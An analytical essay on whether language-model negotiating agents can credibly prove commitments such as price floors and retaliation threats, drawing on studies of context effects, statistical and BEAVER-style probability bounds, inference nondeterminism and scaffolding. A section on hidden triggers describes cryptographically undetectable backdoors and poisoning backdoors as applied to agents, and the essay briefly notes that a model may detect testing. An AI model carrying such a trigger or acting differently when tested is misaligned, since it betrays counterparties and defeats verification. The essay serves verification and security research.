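Suppose the seller proves that its agent has a floor of 600 in all talks of up to five rounds. The proof is valid, but the buyer can keep talking until round six, when the agent might take 550. The buyer doesn't know that it will, but can find out with little effort, and knows from the definition of the region exactly where to try. The proof therefore fails to persuade the buyer that pushing below 600 is pointless, which was its purpose.

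A narrow region can also help the party that offers the proof, because that party can later change the prompt and leave the region. Agent A might prove that, in all contexts that begin with a particular system prompt, it cuts B's data feed whenever the log shows a resale. Once B relies on this, A's owner adds "Ask me before revoking anyone's access" to the prompt. The predicate is still true, but the contexts it covers will not occur again. A seller that has proved it accepts final offers of 650 or more could also change its prompt after the buyer has spent weeks preparing a bid.

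So each side needs the region to include whatever the other side can change. The seller's owner needs the seller's floor to hold for anything a buyer could write. B needs A's commitment to hold for every system prompt A's owner could install, or assurance that the prompt will stay the same. Both need the predicate to hold for any tool results that could turn up.

The omission may be hard to notice. Someone who tested o4-mini only with buyers whose budgets at least matched the wholesale cost would have used four of the five budget levels and found a perfect record. A floor matters most at the fifth level, where buyers' budgets are below the wholesale cost, but leaving that level out would be easy to defend because no deal there can suit both sides.

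### How much the context moves a deal

A narrow region is a bigger worry if models bargain differently under different prompts. The most extensive evidence that they do is in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a supply-chain experiment by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models (a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba). A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low.

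In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Liang and Xu varied the model's tier, the level of demand, who made the first offer and how patient each side was. They set patience with a number in the prompt. At 0.9, a profit lost 10 per cent of its value with each further round, and at 0.4 it lost 60 per cent. Buyers got 40.2 per cent of the surplus when they had 0.4 and the seller had 0.9, and 70.9 per cent when the values were swapped.

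Together the four factors explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that. The remaining variation includes chance and the differences between providers, which were not among the four factors. An impatient party has good reason to settle for less, so it is not a fault for an agent to respond to patience. The models responded too little, since fully rational buyers would have got about 13 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second. Still, an owner can shift the outcome by entering a different number for patience, and a region that fixes this number leaves out much of what the agent might do.

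The differences between providers were also large. When models played against copies of themselves, buyers got 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed all messages and left only numerical offers, and when they removed patience from the prompt. Removing messages did change some individual models' results. GPT-5-mini's buyers got 51.3 per cent instead of 41.9, and three other models also shifted detectably. A model's share also depended on its opponent. As a seller, Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max kept 33.6 per cent of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21.0 per cent against Gemini-3-Pro.

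These figures describe how the parties split the gains, which is only indirect evidence of where they would walk away. A more direct test is whether they obeyed the prompt's rule that neither side accept a loss, which amounts to a floor at zero profit. In the main block, the baseline models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the mid-tier models in 0.6 per cent and the flagships in none. Most of these contracts came from the two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 per cent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 per cent). They were also the oldest models, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made the difference.

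Buyers accepted losses in 5.1 per cent of negotiations, compared with 1.4 per cent for sellers. A seller only had to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer had to estimate how much it would sell when demand was uncertain. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. Whether a model keeps to its limit therefore seems to depend partly on how hard the limit is to work out from the context. An agent probably finds it much easier to keep to its limit in a region where the prompt states it as a single number than in one where the agent has to calculate it.

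Other features of a prompt change the walk-away point without changing the payoffs. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models for the smallest amount they would accept in the ultimatum game. They compared a neutral prompt with 14 that assigned a persona, such as a gender, an age group or an occupation. The answer changed significantly in 51.8 per cent of the 56 comparisons, the highest rate among five tasks. Replacing a free answer with a list of options changed 55 per cent of the decisions across all five. (The SILICA study's result that swapping the order of two actions can transform a model's choices is of the same kind.)

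Yet personas did not significantly change how consistently the same models chose in a separate set of budgeting tasks. This suggests that a persona changes what a model pursues but leaves its reasoning about as coherent as before. A buyer who checks only that the agent behaves rationally would miss the change. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and two of them are small, so personas may affect newer models less.

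The course of the talks also matters. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining over several terms at once. Their agents worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early, but the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each term. If every transcript in a region opens at 700, we would therefore learn little from it about how the agent responds to an opening offer of 200.

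A single question from the seller can move a negotiation into a context where some models bargain much worse. Zhu and colleagues instructed their buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many told it to sellers who asked. The sellers then based their prices on that figure, even where it was above the retail price, and some buyers paid. The stronger models avoided this mistake, but a seller who knew that the others were prone to it could ask every time.

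### What a sample of contexts can establish

Despite this variety, one can rigorously estimate an agent's average behaviour. Chaudhary and colleagues draw n prompts independently from the chosen distribution, count how often the system misbehaves, and convert the count into a confidence interval for the true rate using Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method.

The upper end of the interval is easy to derive when there are no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean contexts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, because any higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

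p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the seller refuses every low offer in 300 independent contexts, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its violation rate is about 1 per cent. A single violation would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million independent contexts without a violation. The flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations, which gives a bound of about 0.4 per cent.

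That last figure holds only for the mixture of conditions in the experiment, where each flagship negotiated with a copy of itself. When the flagships negotiated with one another, three deals left at least one side with a loss, all among the 480 deals in which Qwen3-Max was the seller. These three could be due to chance, but the earlier bound doesn't apply to them either way, because talks with a different opponent come from a different distribution.

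The bound also depends on the contexts being independent. If the 300 contexts were ten turns from each of 30 negotiations, and an agent that gives way at one turn tends to give way throughout, the sample would contain little more information than 30 independent contexts, for which the bound is 9.5 per cent.

Who draws the sample also matters. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of showing no violations in 300 contexts. If its owner privately runs the test 20 times with fresh samples, the chance that at least one run shows no violations is about 63 per cent, and the owner can publish that run. The buyer should therefore draw the contexts, or the two sides should generate the random numbers together after the owner has fixed the model. Even then, the model might detect that it is being tested, which matters more for a threat than for a floor.

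The same method can show that a system is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues find with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small model, reveals private email information at least 24 per cent of the time under a distribution of hostile prompts. They argue that isolated failures are inevitable in an input space this large, and that statistical guarantees of this kind are therefore the strongest that deployed systems can have. That seems too pessimistic for a seller whose template is small enough to run in full, but for free conversation it may be right. (Bounding all the replies that sampling could produce for one prompt is a different problem, which the next section discusses.)

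### When the opponent chooses the context

A certificate over a distribution of contexts limits the average violation rate. But the other side writes much of the context in a negotiation, so the contexts aren't random.

Suppose the seller agent accepts 550 whenever a buyer mentions a sick relative, and such a message appears in one of every 10,000 test contexts. The true violation rate is 0.01 per cent, so a certified bound of 1 per cent is correct. A test of 300 contexts has a 97 per cent chance of missing the problem. A buyer who discovers it can mention a sick relative every time and always get the item for 550.

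The remaining protection depends on how far the buyer can depart from the test distribution. If the buyer is at most K times as likely as the test to produce any given context, its chance of getting a violation is at most K times the average rate. A bound of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent when K is 10, and gives no protection when K is 100. For the buyer with the sick relative, K is 10,000. A bound of one in a million would still limit that buyer's chance of getting a violation to 1 per cent, which is the best reason to run three million tests.

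An average over negotiation contexts may be good enough for a shop whose customers haggle in their own words and don't share tactics, at least until one of them posts a successful tactic online. It is a poor basis for a deal with a single well-resourced opponent who can practise on a copy of the model first.

The tester can also search for contexts that cause failures, or give hostile contexts more weight. This is worth doing because the owner can repair every failure found. But if the search finds none, a buyer with more time or a better method might still find one.

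### Hidden triggers

Some weaknesses can't be found by any such search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. They prove that the firm can return a network with a hidden trigger. Anyone who has the firm's secret key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Without the key, no efficient test that only feeds in applications and reads the answers can find even one input on which the network differs from an honest version.

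The result holds for any classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) if digital signatures are secure. In effect, the altered application carries a signature that the network detects and that only the key holder can produce. Someone who sees several altered applications still can't make a new one.

An agent that accepts or rejects offers is also a classifier, so the firm that supplied the seller's model could sell the key to a buyer, who could then set the price. A's owner could also keep a key that switches retaliation off. B could then stage three million breaches, see A cut the feed every time, and still get no retaliation after a real breach. The statistical certificate would be correct, because inputs with a valid signature almost never occur by chance.

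For two simple kinds of network, and again under standard cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell a network with a trigger from an honest one. An efficient verifier that works from the weights and never certifies a false predicate has to reject the network with the trigger. Since it can't tell the two apart, it must nearly always reject the honest network as well.

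The owner would then have to supply further evidence, such as a proof that the training, including the random numbers used in it, was honest. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this possible in principle, but say it would take the trainer considerably more work than the training. Such a proof also suits a customer who buys only computing power better than one who depends on the supplier's expertise.

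Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a more common way of planting triggers can't achieve this secrecy. In this method, the attacker influences the model only through the labels of training examples. Any training procedure that can install the trigger condition from such examples can also be used to learn the condition from them. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the condition. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that worked for the attacker but couldn't be reconstructed. This doesn't contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose triggers are planted in other ways. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of the trigger, and A's owner has no reason to give B any.

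The two sides can rule out a hidden trigger if the region is small enough to check completely. Suppose the software shows the model only the current offer, the outside option and whether the offer is final. With 1,000 possible prices, 1,000 possible outside options, and an offer that is either final or not, there are two million contexts. The two sides can run the model on all of them, and any trigger among them would show up as a violation. But the agent could not respond to anything else the buyer wrote, including a proposal that would leave both sides better off.

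## What sampling randomness does to the predicate

Running the seller's model once on each of two million contexts shows what it will do in them only if it always gives the same reply to the same context. Language models normally don't, because the software picks each token at random, using probabilities computed from the weights. If the seller's floor is 600 and a buyer offers 590, the weights determine only how likely the agent is to accept.

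Sampling randomness makes the floor predicate false as written. Softmax computes each token's probability from an exponential, so the probability is always positive. A complete reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Every finite text is therefore a possible reply to every context, including "Accept" in reply to an offer of 1.

Operators can adjust the randomness with a setting called the temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose "Reject" has a score of 5, "Accept" has a score of 0 and no other token matters. The agent accepts with probability 0.67 per cent at temperature 1 and 0.0045 per cent at temperature 0.5. This probability shrinks further as the temperature falls but stays positive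 at every temperature above zero.

Some of these probabilities are too small to matter. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for replies in which Microsoft's Phi-4 used forbidden words. In one set-up, they proved that the probability of such a reply was at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1 and at least 3.59 × 10⁻³⁴ at temperature 0.4, though the true values may be much larger. An agent that accepted each bad offer with a probability of exactly 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ would have about a 2 per cent chance of accepting at least one of a trillion such offers. It would still be false that this agent never accepts a bad offer, but that is a fault in the definition.

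### Three ways to repair "never"

One fix is to keep the earlier assumption of greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. The original predicate then works again, apart from rounding errors, discussed below. But it doesn't show how close the agent came to accepting. Suppose the model's first token is "Reject" with probability 0.4, and "Accept", "Deal" or "Yes" with probability 0.2 each. A greedy agent always rejects, while a sampled one accepts 60 per cent of the time. If the owner proves a floor for the greedy agent and later turns sampling back on, the proof no longer applies, even though the weights haven't changed. Greedy decoding also makes any weakness repeatable, because a message that gets a bad offer accepted once will get it accepted every time.

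Another repair is to restrict which tokens the software can draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. If p is 0.99 and "Reject" has a probability of 0.993, the software cannot draw "Accept", so "never" can be literally true of an agent whose wording still varies from run to run.

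But a small change in the context can make acceptance possible again. If the probability of "Reject" falls to 0.985 and "Accept" is the next most likely output at 0.01, the software keeps both, and the agent accepts about once in a hundred times. The claim also depends on both the weights and the sampling rule, so whoever controls the rule can make the claim false without changing the weights.

The remaining repair replaces "never" with a small probability e:

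- for every context c in C with x(c) < r, the probability that O classifies the reply to c as an acceptance is at most e.

The acceptance predicate changes in the same way, requiring the agent to accept a final offer of at least r with probability at least 1 − e. Of the three repairs, this one is closest to a claim about the weights because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. It gives up certainty, and it is harder to prove because a proof must account for every possible reply. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson bounds from the last section, which average over contexts, it holds in each context separately, so a buyer can't get around it by choosing an unusual context within C.

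### Small chances over many rounds

A buyer can still get around it by asking again. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of accepting 550 each time, and the buyer offers 550 in twenty rounds. If the draws are independent, the chance that the agent accepts at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The agent can reconsider a rejection in the next round, but an acceptance ends the talks, so the buyer needs to succeed only once. If all twenty attempts fail, the buyer can still offer 600. With no limit on the number of rounds, the chance of a sale at 550 passes one half after 69 attempts and approaches certainty as the attempts continue.

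So the bound has to cover the whole negotiation:

- for every way a buyer could behave in talks of up to n rounds, the probability that the agent ever accepts an offer below r is at most e.

To keep the total chance of violating the predicate at 1 per cent over twenty rounds, the chance in each round must be at most about 0.05 per cent. The rounds don't need to be independent, as long as this limit holds in every context that could arise, including those the buyer creates by using the agent's earlier replies. But the number of draws must be known, and it increases when software retries a failed reply.

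Wrongly rejecting good offers doesn't cause the same problem. A final offer comes once, so an agent that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good final offers loses about 1 per cent of those deals. If it wrongly rejects a good offer earlier in the talks, the buyer can usually make the offer again.

### Threats that work by chance

A threat needs much less reliability. In the data-feed example, where a cut would lower B's payoff by 100, B is better off keeping its word once the chance of a cut exceeds 30 per cent. A retaliation predicate with a probability of at least 0.31 is therefore enough to deter a B that cares only about its average payoff.

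Repetition now helps A. If A has five replies in which to respond to a breach and a 7 per cent chance of cutting the feed in each, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.93⁵, or just over 30 per cent. An agent can therefore deter breaches even if it is unlikely to punish one in any single reply.

Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A government that threatens to start a ruinous war may not be believed, but it can threaten to take a step that might lead to one, with the outcome partly outside its control. This threat is easier to believe because the government's expected loss from carrying it out is smaller. A loses 40 by cutting the feed, but a 31 per cent risk of cutting it gives A an expected loss of only 12.4.

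A sampled language model seems well suited to such threats because its final choice is random, but the threat is credible only if A's owner can't change the sampling settings or discard an unwelcome draw. After a breach, the owner would still rather lose nothing than 12.4, and may be able to avoid the risk by changing the temperature. If "cut the feed" has a 31 per cent chance and "do nothing" has 69, greedy decoding picks "do nothing" every time.

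The risk of accidental retaliation also accumulates. If A has a 0.1 per cent chance of cutting the feed in each reply without any breach, the chance over 50 replies is about 5 per cent, so B loses 5 on average even if it keeps its word. To deter B, the chance of losing the feed after a breach must exceed the chance without one by more than 30 percentage points, so here it must exceed 35 per cent.

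### A curve instead of a point

A sampled agent has no single price at which its answer changes from no to yes. Instead, its probability of accepting varies with the price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller's reply is always "Accept" or "Reject" and that it accepts a final offer x with probability

a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 600)/10)).

The agent accepts 550 with a probability of 0.7 per cent, 590 with 27 per cent, 600 with 50 per cent and 650 with 99.3 per cent. With e set to 1 per cent, it has a floor of about 554 and reliably accepts only from about 646. Between those prices, neither predicate holds. Halving the temperature halves the width of this band, and greedy decoding reduces it to a step at 600, where the two scores are equal.

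Corazzini and colleagues sampled Gemma at temperature 1, so they could have plotted such a curve. Their switching point, where acceptance passes one half, summarizes the middle of the curve reasonably well. But a floor depends on the curve's lower end, and 100 repetitions give little information about it, since an agent that accepts a bad offer 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of rejecting it in all 100.

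Repeated offers also shift the curve. If the seller above accepts a given price with the same probability in every round, a buyer who offers 567 in twenty rounds has about an even chance of getting the item. The agent's threshold is therefore about 567 over twenty rounds, compared with 600 in a single-round test.

### Bounding the probability with BEAVER

Proving a probabilistic predicate requires a bound on the total probability of all the replies that count as accepting. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes such a bound for one prompt at a time. It stores partial replies in a token tree, whose branches are possible next tokens. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The tips of the branches explored so far form the frontier. Each tip is either a complete reply that the oracle has classified or a partial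 reply still to be explored.

The method repeatedly picks the most probable unresolved tip. If the reply there is unfinished, the model runs once (a forward pass) to compute the probability of every possible next token. If the reply is complete, the oracle classifies it. The search stops when no unresolved tip has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

In this example, the seller is offered 590, the tolerance is 0.01 and the probabilities are invented. The first forward pass gives "Reject" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.06 and "Accept" 0.02. All other first tokens total 0.02, and none of them is above the tolerance by itself.

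| Step | Refusals found | Acceptances found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty reply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Extend "Reject": it ends there with 0.892 and continues with 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Classify "Reject" as a refusal | 0.892 | 0 | 0.108 |
| Extend "I": "I decline" 0.052, "I accept" 0.006, other 0.002 | 0.892 | 0 | 0.108 |
| Extend "I decline": it ends there with 0.050 and continues with 0.002 | 0.892 | 0 | 0.108 |
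| Classify "I decline" as a refusal | 0.942 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Extend "Accept": it ends there with 0.019 and continues with 0.001 | 0.942 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Classify "Accept" as an acceptance | 0.942 | 0.019 | 0.039 |

The probability of accepting is at least 0.019, the amount already found, and at most 0.058, which it would reach if every unresolved reply were an acceptance. Five forward passes are therefore enough to disprove a floor with e at 1 per cent and prove one with e at 6 per cent. With a tolerance of 0.005, the search would also explore "I accept" and narrow the gap between the two bounds.

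The bounds are valid at every step, so a tester can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no method that builds the tree one forward pass at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than theirs. Adding tokens can never make a partial reply more probable, so any such method must extend every partial reply whose probability is above the tolerance, and theirs extends only those.

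BEAVER was tested on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 hostile prompts for each of three kinds of violation: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to a violation. The comparison method drew complete replies at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many, with about two thirds of the passes. Sampling wastes passes because it keeps drawing the same likely replies, as it would keep drawing "Reject" in the example.

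The email task is closest to accepting or rejecting an offer, since the replies were at most 16 tokens long. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt on this task, and its upper and lower bounds differed by at most 4.3 percentage points on average. Code was much harder, even with replies of at most 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the bounds couldn't classify 143 of the 300 prompts as risky or safe. Cutting the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from about 1,160 to 6,125, but 99 prompts were still undecided and the bounds still differed by 15 percentage points on average.

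A gap that wide is useless for proving a floor with e at 0.05 per cent. It could be good enough for a threat, since bounds of 35 and 50 per cent would show that A deters B. A seller who needs a tight floor could restrict the reply to one of two tokens, "Accept" or "Reject". One forward pass then gives, without any search, the exact probability of each token in that context.

The method needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so a buyer who only exchanges messages with the agent can't use it. Wadhwa and colleagues also limit their guarantees to temperature 1, and an agent running at another temperature would need its own calculation.

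### A bound from one side

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree but look only for violations. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless replies, then use the difference to guide the search towards branches that seem likely to turn harmful. Errors in this guidance don't invalidate the result, because the method counts only violations that the oracle confirms. The sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the chance of a violation.

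The search can reveal risks that sampling would almost certainly miss. In the Phi-4 experiment at temperature 1, it found violations within a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, while ordinary sampling found none. But it can't show that the model is safe, because the unexplored branches may contain more violations. It gives only a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ is compatible with a true probability of 10 per cent.

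Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' one-sided method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. On toxicity, the one-sided method proved 6 prompts risky for one model and 20 for the other, while BEAVER proved 8 and 47. The one-sided method proved none safe. The comparison somewhat favours BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if violations are more common than one in ten, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their method to find very rare violations.

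A lower bound's usefulness depends on which output the oracle checks for. If the oracle checks for acceptances of 590, the bound can refute a floor but not prove one. If it checks for the command that cuts B's feed, a lower bound above 30 per cent proves that the threat is strong enough, whether the true figure is 35 or 95. To show that A rarely cuts the feed without a breach, A would need an upper bound.

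### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of accepting is then the sum, over all possible chains, of each chain's probability times the probability of accepting after it. There are too many chains to list. If a model had only two plausible choices at each of 1,000 tokens, it could write 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains.

The tree search soon fails even when the reasoning is fairly predictable. If each token in a chain has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole chain falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop before reaching the answer, leaving nearly all the probability unresolved.

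Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample the reasoning chains and compute bounds only for the answer that follows each one. They drew 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models. With a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, 9 of the 10 code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A negotiating agent like this might have a firm floor after one chain and none after another, even with the same offer and instructions.

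Reading the chain of thought doesn't reliably tell you what the answer will be either. When the R1 model's reasoning on a toxicity prompt ended with a decision to refuse, the answer was still provably risky in 6 of 103 cases. The mismatch was more common for code, but mostly because the draft in the reasoning stopped before reaching the insecure line.

Reasoning may help an agent keep to its limit, as Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment weakly suggested, but it also makes that limit harder for the seller to prove. The seller can still estimate the risk by sampling. If 6,000 independent replies to one context include no acceptance, the probability of acceptance in that context is below about 0.05 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, however many reasoning chains are possible. This result is statistical and does not cover the next offer, which creates a new context.

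### When temperature zero is still random

In practice, greedy decoding often doesn't remove the randomness, though in theory it should. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

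This happens because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The seller's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

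Thinking Machines Lab argues that the results vary mainly because the batch varies, not because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought, because the same batch gives the same result every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sampler's draws, removes only the sampling randomness. Removing the remaining variation requires changing how the server does its arithmetic.

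Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times in each set-up, on four types of chip. The variation was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and very small near 0 or 1. The softmax function explains this. With two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01δ when p is 0.01.

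For a one-word reply, rounding should therefore matter mainly at prices where the agent is nearly indifferent. It might change the reply to an offer of 600 but is unlikely to change the reply to an offer of 500. Rounding can more easily affect an agent that reasons first, because it can flip a near-tie between tokens anywhere in the reasoning and change the text that follows.

Engineers have found ways to remove the effect of batching. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the better of two versions increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models,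 adopted the technique. *LLM-42* (2026) instead proposes having the server generate tokens speculatively and then verify them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines extra training of the model meant to stop rounding from flipping near-ties.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips and the numeric format also change outputs, even under greedy decoding. A proof for one server may therefore fail on another with the same weights. BEAVER's bounds may vary too, because they rely on computed probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues give run-to-run variation as one reason why some of their counts changed by up to two prompts between experiments.

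The seller could allow for rounding by proving a margin. Suppose its reply is a single token, "Accept" or "Reject". The predicate could then be:

- for every context c in C with x(c) < r, the score of "Reject" exceeds the score of "Accept" by at least g.

If the margin g is larger than any change that rounding can cause, greedy decoding refuses the offer on every machine whose rounding stays within that limit. At temperature 1, the probability of accepting is at most 1/(1 + e^g), where e is now the base of the exponential. A margin of 7.6, plus a little extra for rounding, gives the 0.05 per cent needed for twenty rounds.

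## What the software around the model does to the predicate

A buyer never negotiates with the weights alone. The scaffolding determines what the model reads, how often it runs and what happens to its replies. So "the seller has a floor of 600" can mean two different things. As a predicate of the weights, it concerns the model's replies to contexts in C. As a predicate of the deployed system, it concerns sales:

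- whatever the buyer writes, the system never completes a sale at a price below 600.

The buyer cares only about sales, but a proof about a model is a proof about replies.

### Neither predicate implies the other

Suppose the scaffolding has a rule that sends a rejection instead whenever the model accepts a price below 600. If the system has no other way to make a sale, its floor of 600 holds for any weights, even those of a model that accepts every offer. Anyone can prove this by reading the rule, without running the model. But the proof gives no information about the weights, and if the owner moves the same model to software without the rule, it may sell for 10.

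Now suppose instead that the weights have a floor of 600 for every context in C. The software can still make the system sell for less:

- It retries. If the model accepts 590 with a probability of 0.05 per cent, software that discards every rejection and draws again will get an acceptance after about 2,000 draws on average.
- It edits the history. The buyer offers 550, the software shows the model an offer of 650, and the model's "Accept" goes back to the buyer.
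- It swaps the model. When the server is busy, the software sends the talks to a cheaper model that nobody has checked.
- It lets a person overrule the model. The owner gets impatient and accepts 560 by hand.

In each case the proof about the weights remains correct.

### When a proof about the weights carries over

A floor proved for the weights also holds for the system if the scaffolding meets three conditions:

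1. It gives the model only contexts in C, and the offer in the context is the one the buyer made.
2. It draws one reply per turn, from the weights that the proof covers.
3. It forwards the reply unchanged, and nothing else in the system can complete a sale.

To see why, suppose the system accepts an offer of 590. By condition 3, the acceptance was the model's reply. By condition 1, the model was reading a context in C with an offer of 590. Under greedy decoding, the floor predicate rules this out. With sampling, condition 2 keeps its probability in that turn to at most e. (A sale can also come from the model's own asking price, so the weights must satisfy the condition on proposals as well.)

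The limit of one draw can be relaxed slightly. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, when a model's reply did not have the required format, the software asked it once more. If software does this at most once per turn, and only after an unreadable reply, the chance of a bad acceptance is at most 2e. To keep that chance at or below e, the seller has to prove a bound half as large, for a region that includes the repair request. The software must never use a rejection as a reason to draw again.

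The acceptance predicate must also require that the software run the model whenever a final offer arrives. A system that never runs its model never sells below its floor, because it never sells at all. Likewise, a retaliation commitment in agent A's weights deters agent B only if the software will run the model after a breach and include the log in its input.

### Memory, tools and an approval step

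Most deployed agents have features that can violate these conditions. Suppose the seller's software keeps notes between talks, and one note reads "Told this buyer last week that 580 might work." If C contains only transcripts without notes, the proof doesn't cover this context, and the note could well change how the model bargains, since even irrelevant wording can do so. Long talks cause a similar problem when the software replaces the early rounds with a summary, because the summary may omit the seller's limit. The owner can extend C to include every possible note, which makes the proof harder, or restrict the notes to a few typed fields, such as the round number and the last asking price.

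Tools can give the agent false information. Suppose the seller checks the owner's inbox to see whether the firm offer of 600 still stands, and sets its floor by the outside option it finds there. A buyer who forges an email withdrawing that offer might get the item for 300. The floor predicate remains true, because it refers to the outside option stated in the context. Tools can also break condition 3. If the agent can issue invoices, it can sell at 560 by invoice without using the acceptance command that the oracle detects.

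An approval step affects the two sides of the walk-away point differently. If the owner can only approve or block sales, the floor still holds, because blocking a sale can't create a sale below the floor. The acceptance predicate fails, because the owner can block a final offer of 650 and hold out for more. In general, a step that can only turn acceptances into rejections preserves the floor, and one that can only turn rejections into acceptances preserves the acceptance predicate. A step that lets the owner change the price preserves neither.

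Requiring approval weakens threats most. If A's owner has to approve the command that cuts the feed, B can expect the owner to refuse after a breach, regardless of what the model outputs.

### Putting the commitment in simple code

The scaffolding can undo a commitment in the model's weights, so it may be better to put the commitment in the scaffolding. A price rule there needs only one comparison, and its proof doesn't depend on the wording of the negotiation, the sampling settings or the chip's rounding.

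People who build tests for negotiating agents already put an opponent's limit in code when they need it to be definite. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents that run online shops, does this with each supplier's floor. In one example, a supplier quotes ¥149.81 for a product and has a hidden floor of ¥101.27. No rule ends the talks after a fixed number of rounds, so the floor has to hold however long the shop's agent keeps pushing.

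Zhang and colleagues also used code to determine their simulated counterpart's every price, acceptance and walk-away, and used GPT-5.2 only to write the accompanying messages. The counterpart's probability of accepting an offer is a product whose first factor is 0 if the offer is worse than its reservation value and 1 otherwise. This factor is enough to prove that the counterpart never accepts an offer worse than its reservation value, however complicated the rest of the formula is.

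The thirteen language models tested against this counterpart received their own limits only in the prompt. Seven committed no critical violations, which include invalid actions as well as breaches of the limit, in 1,800 negotiations each. The other six committed them in 0.06 to 2.06 per cent of theirs. Three simple programs, which conceded a fixed share of their remaining room with each offer, also committed none, but the best of them captured only 39 per cent of the available surplus, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An owner who wants both a firm limit and good bargaining could therefore have a strong model negotiate while a line of code enforces the limit.

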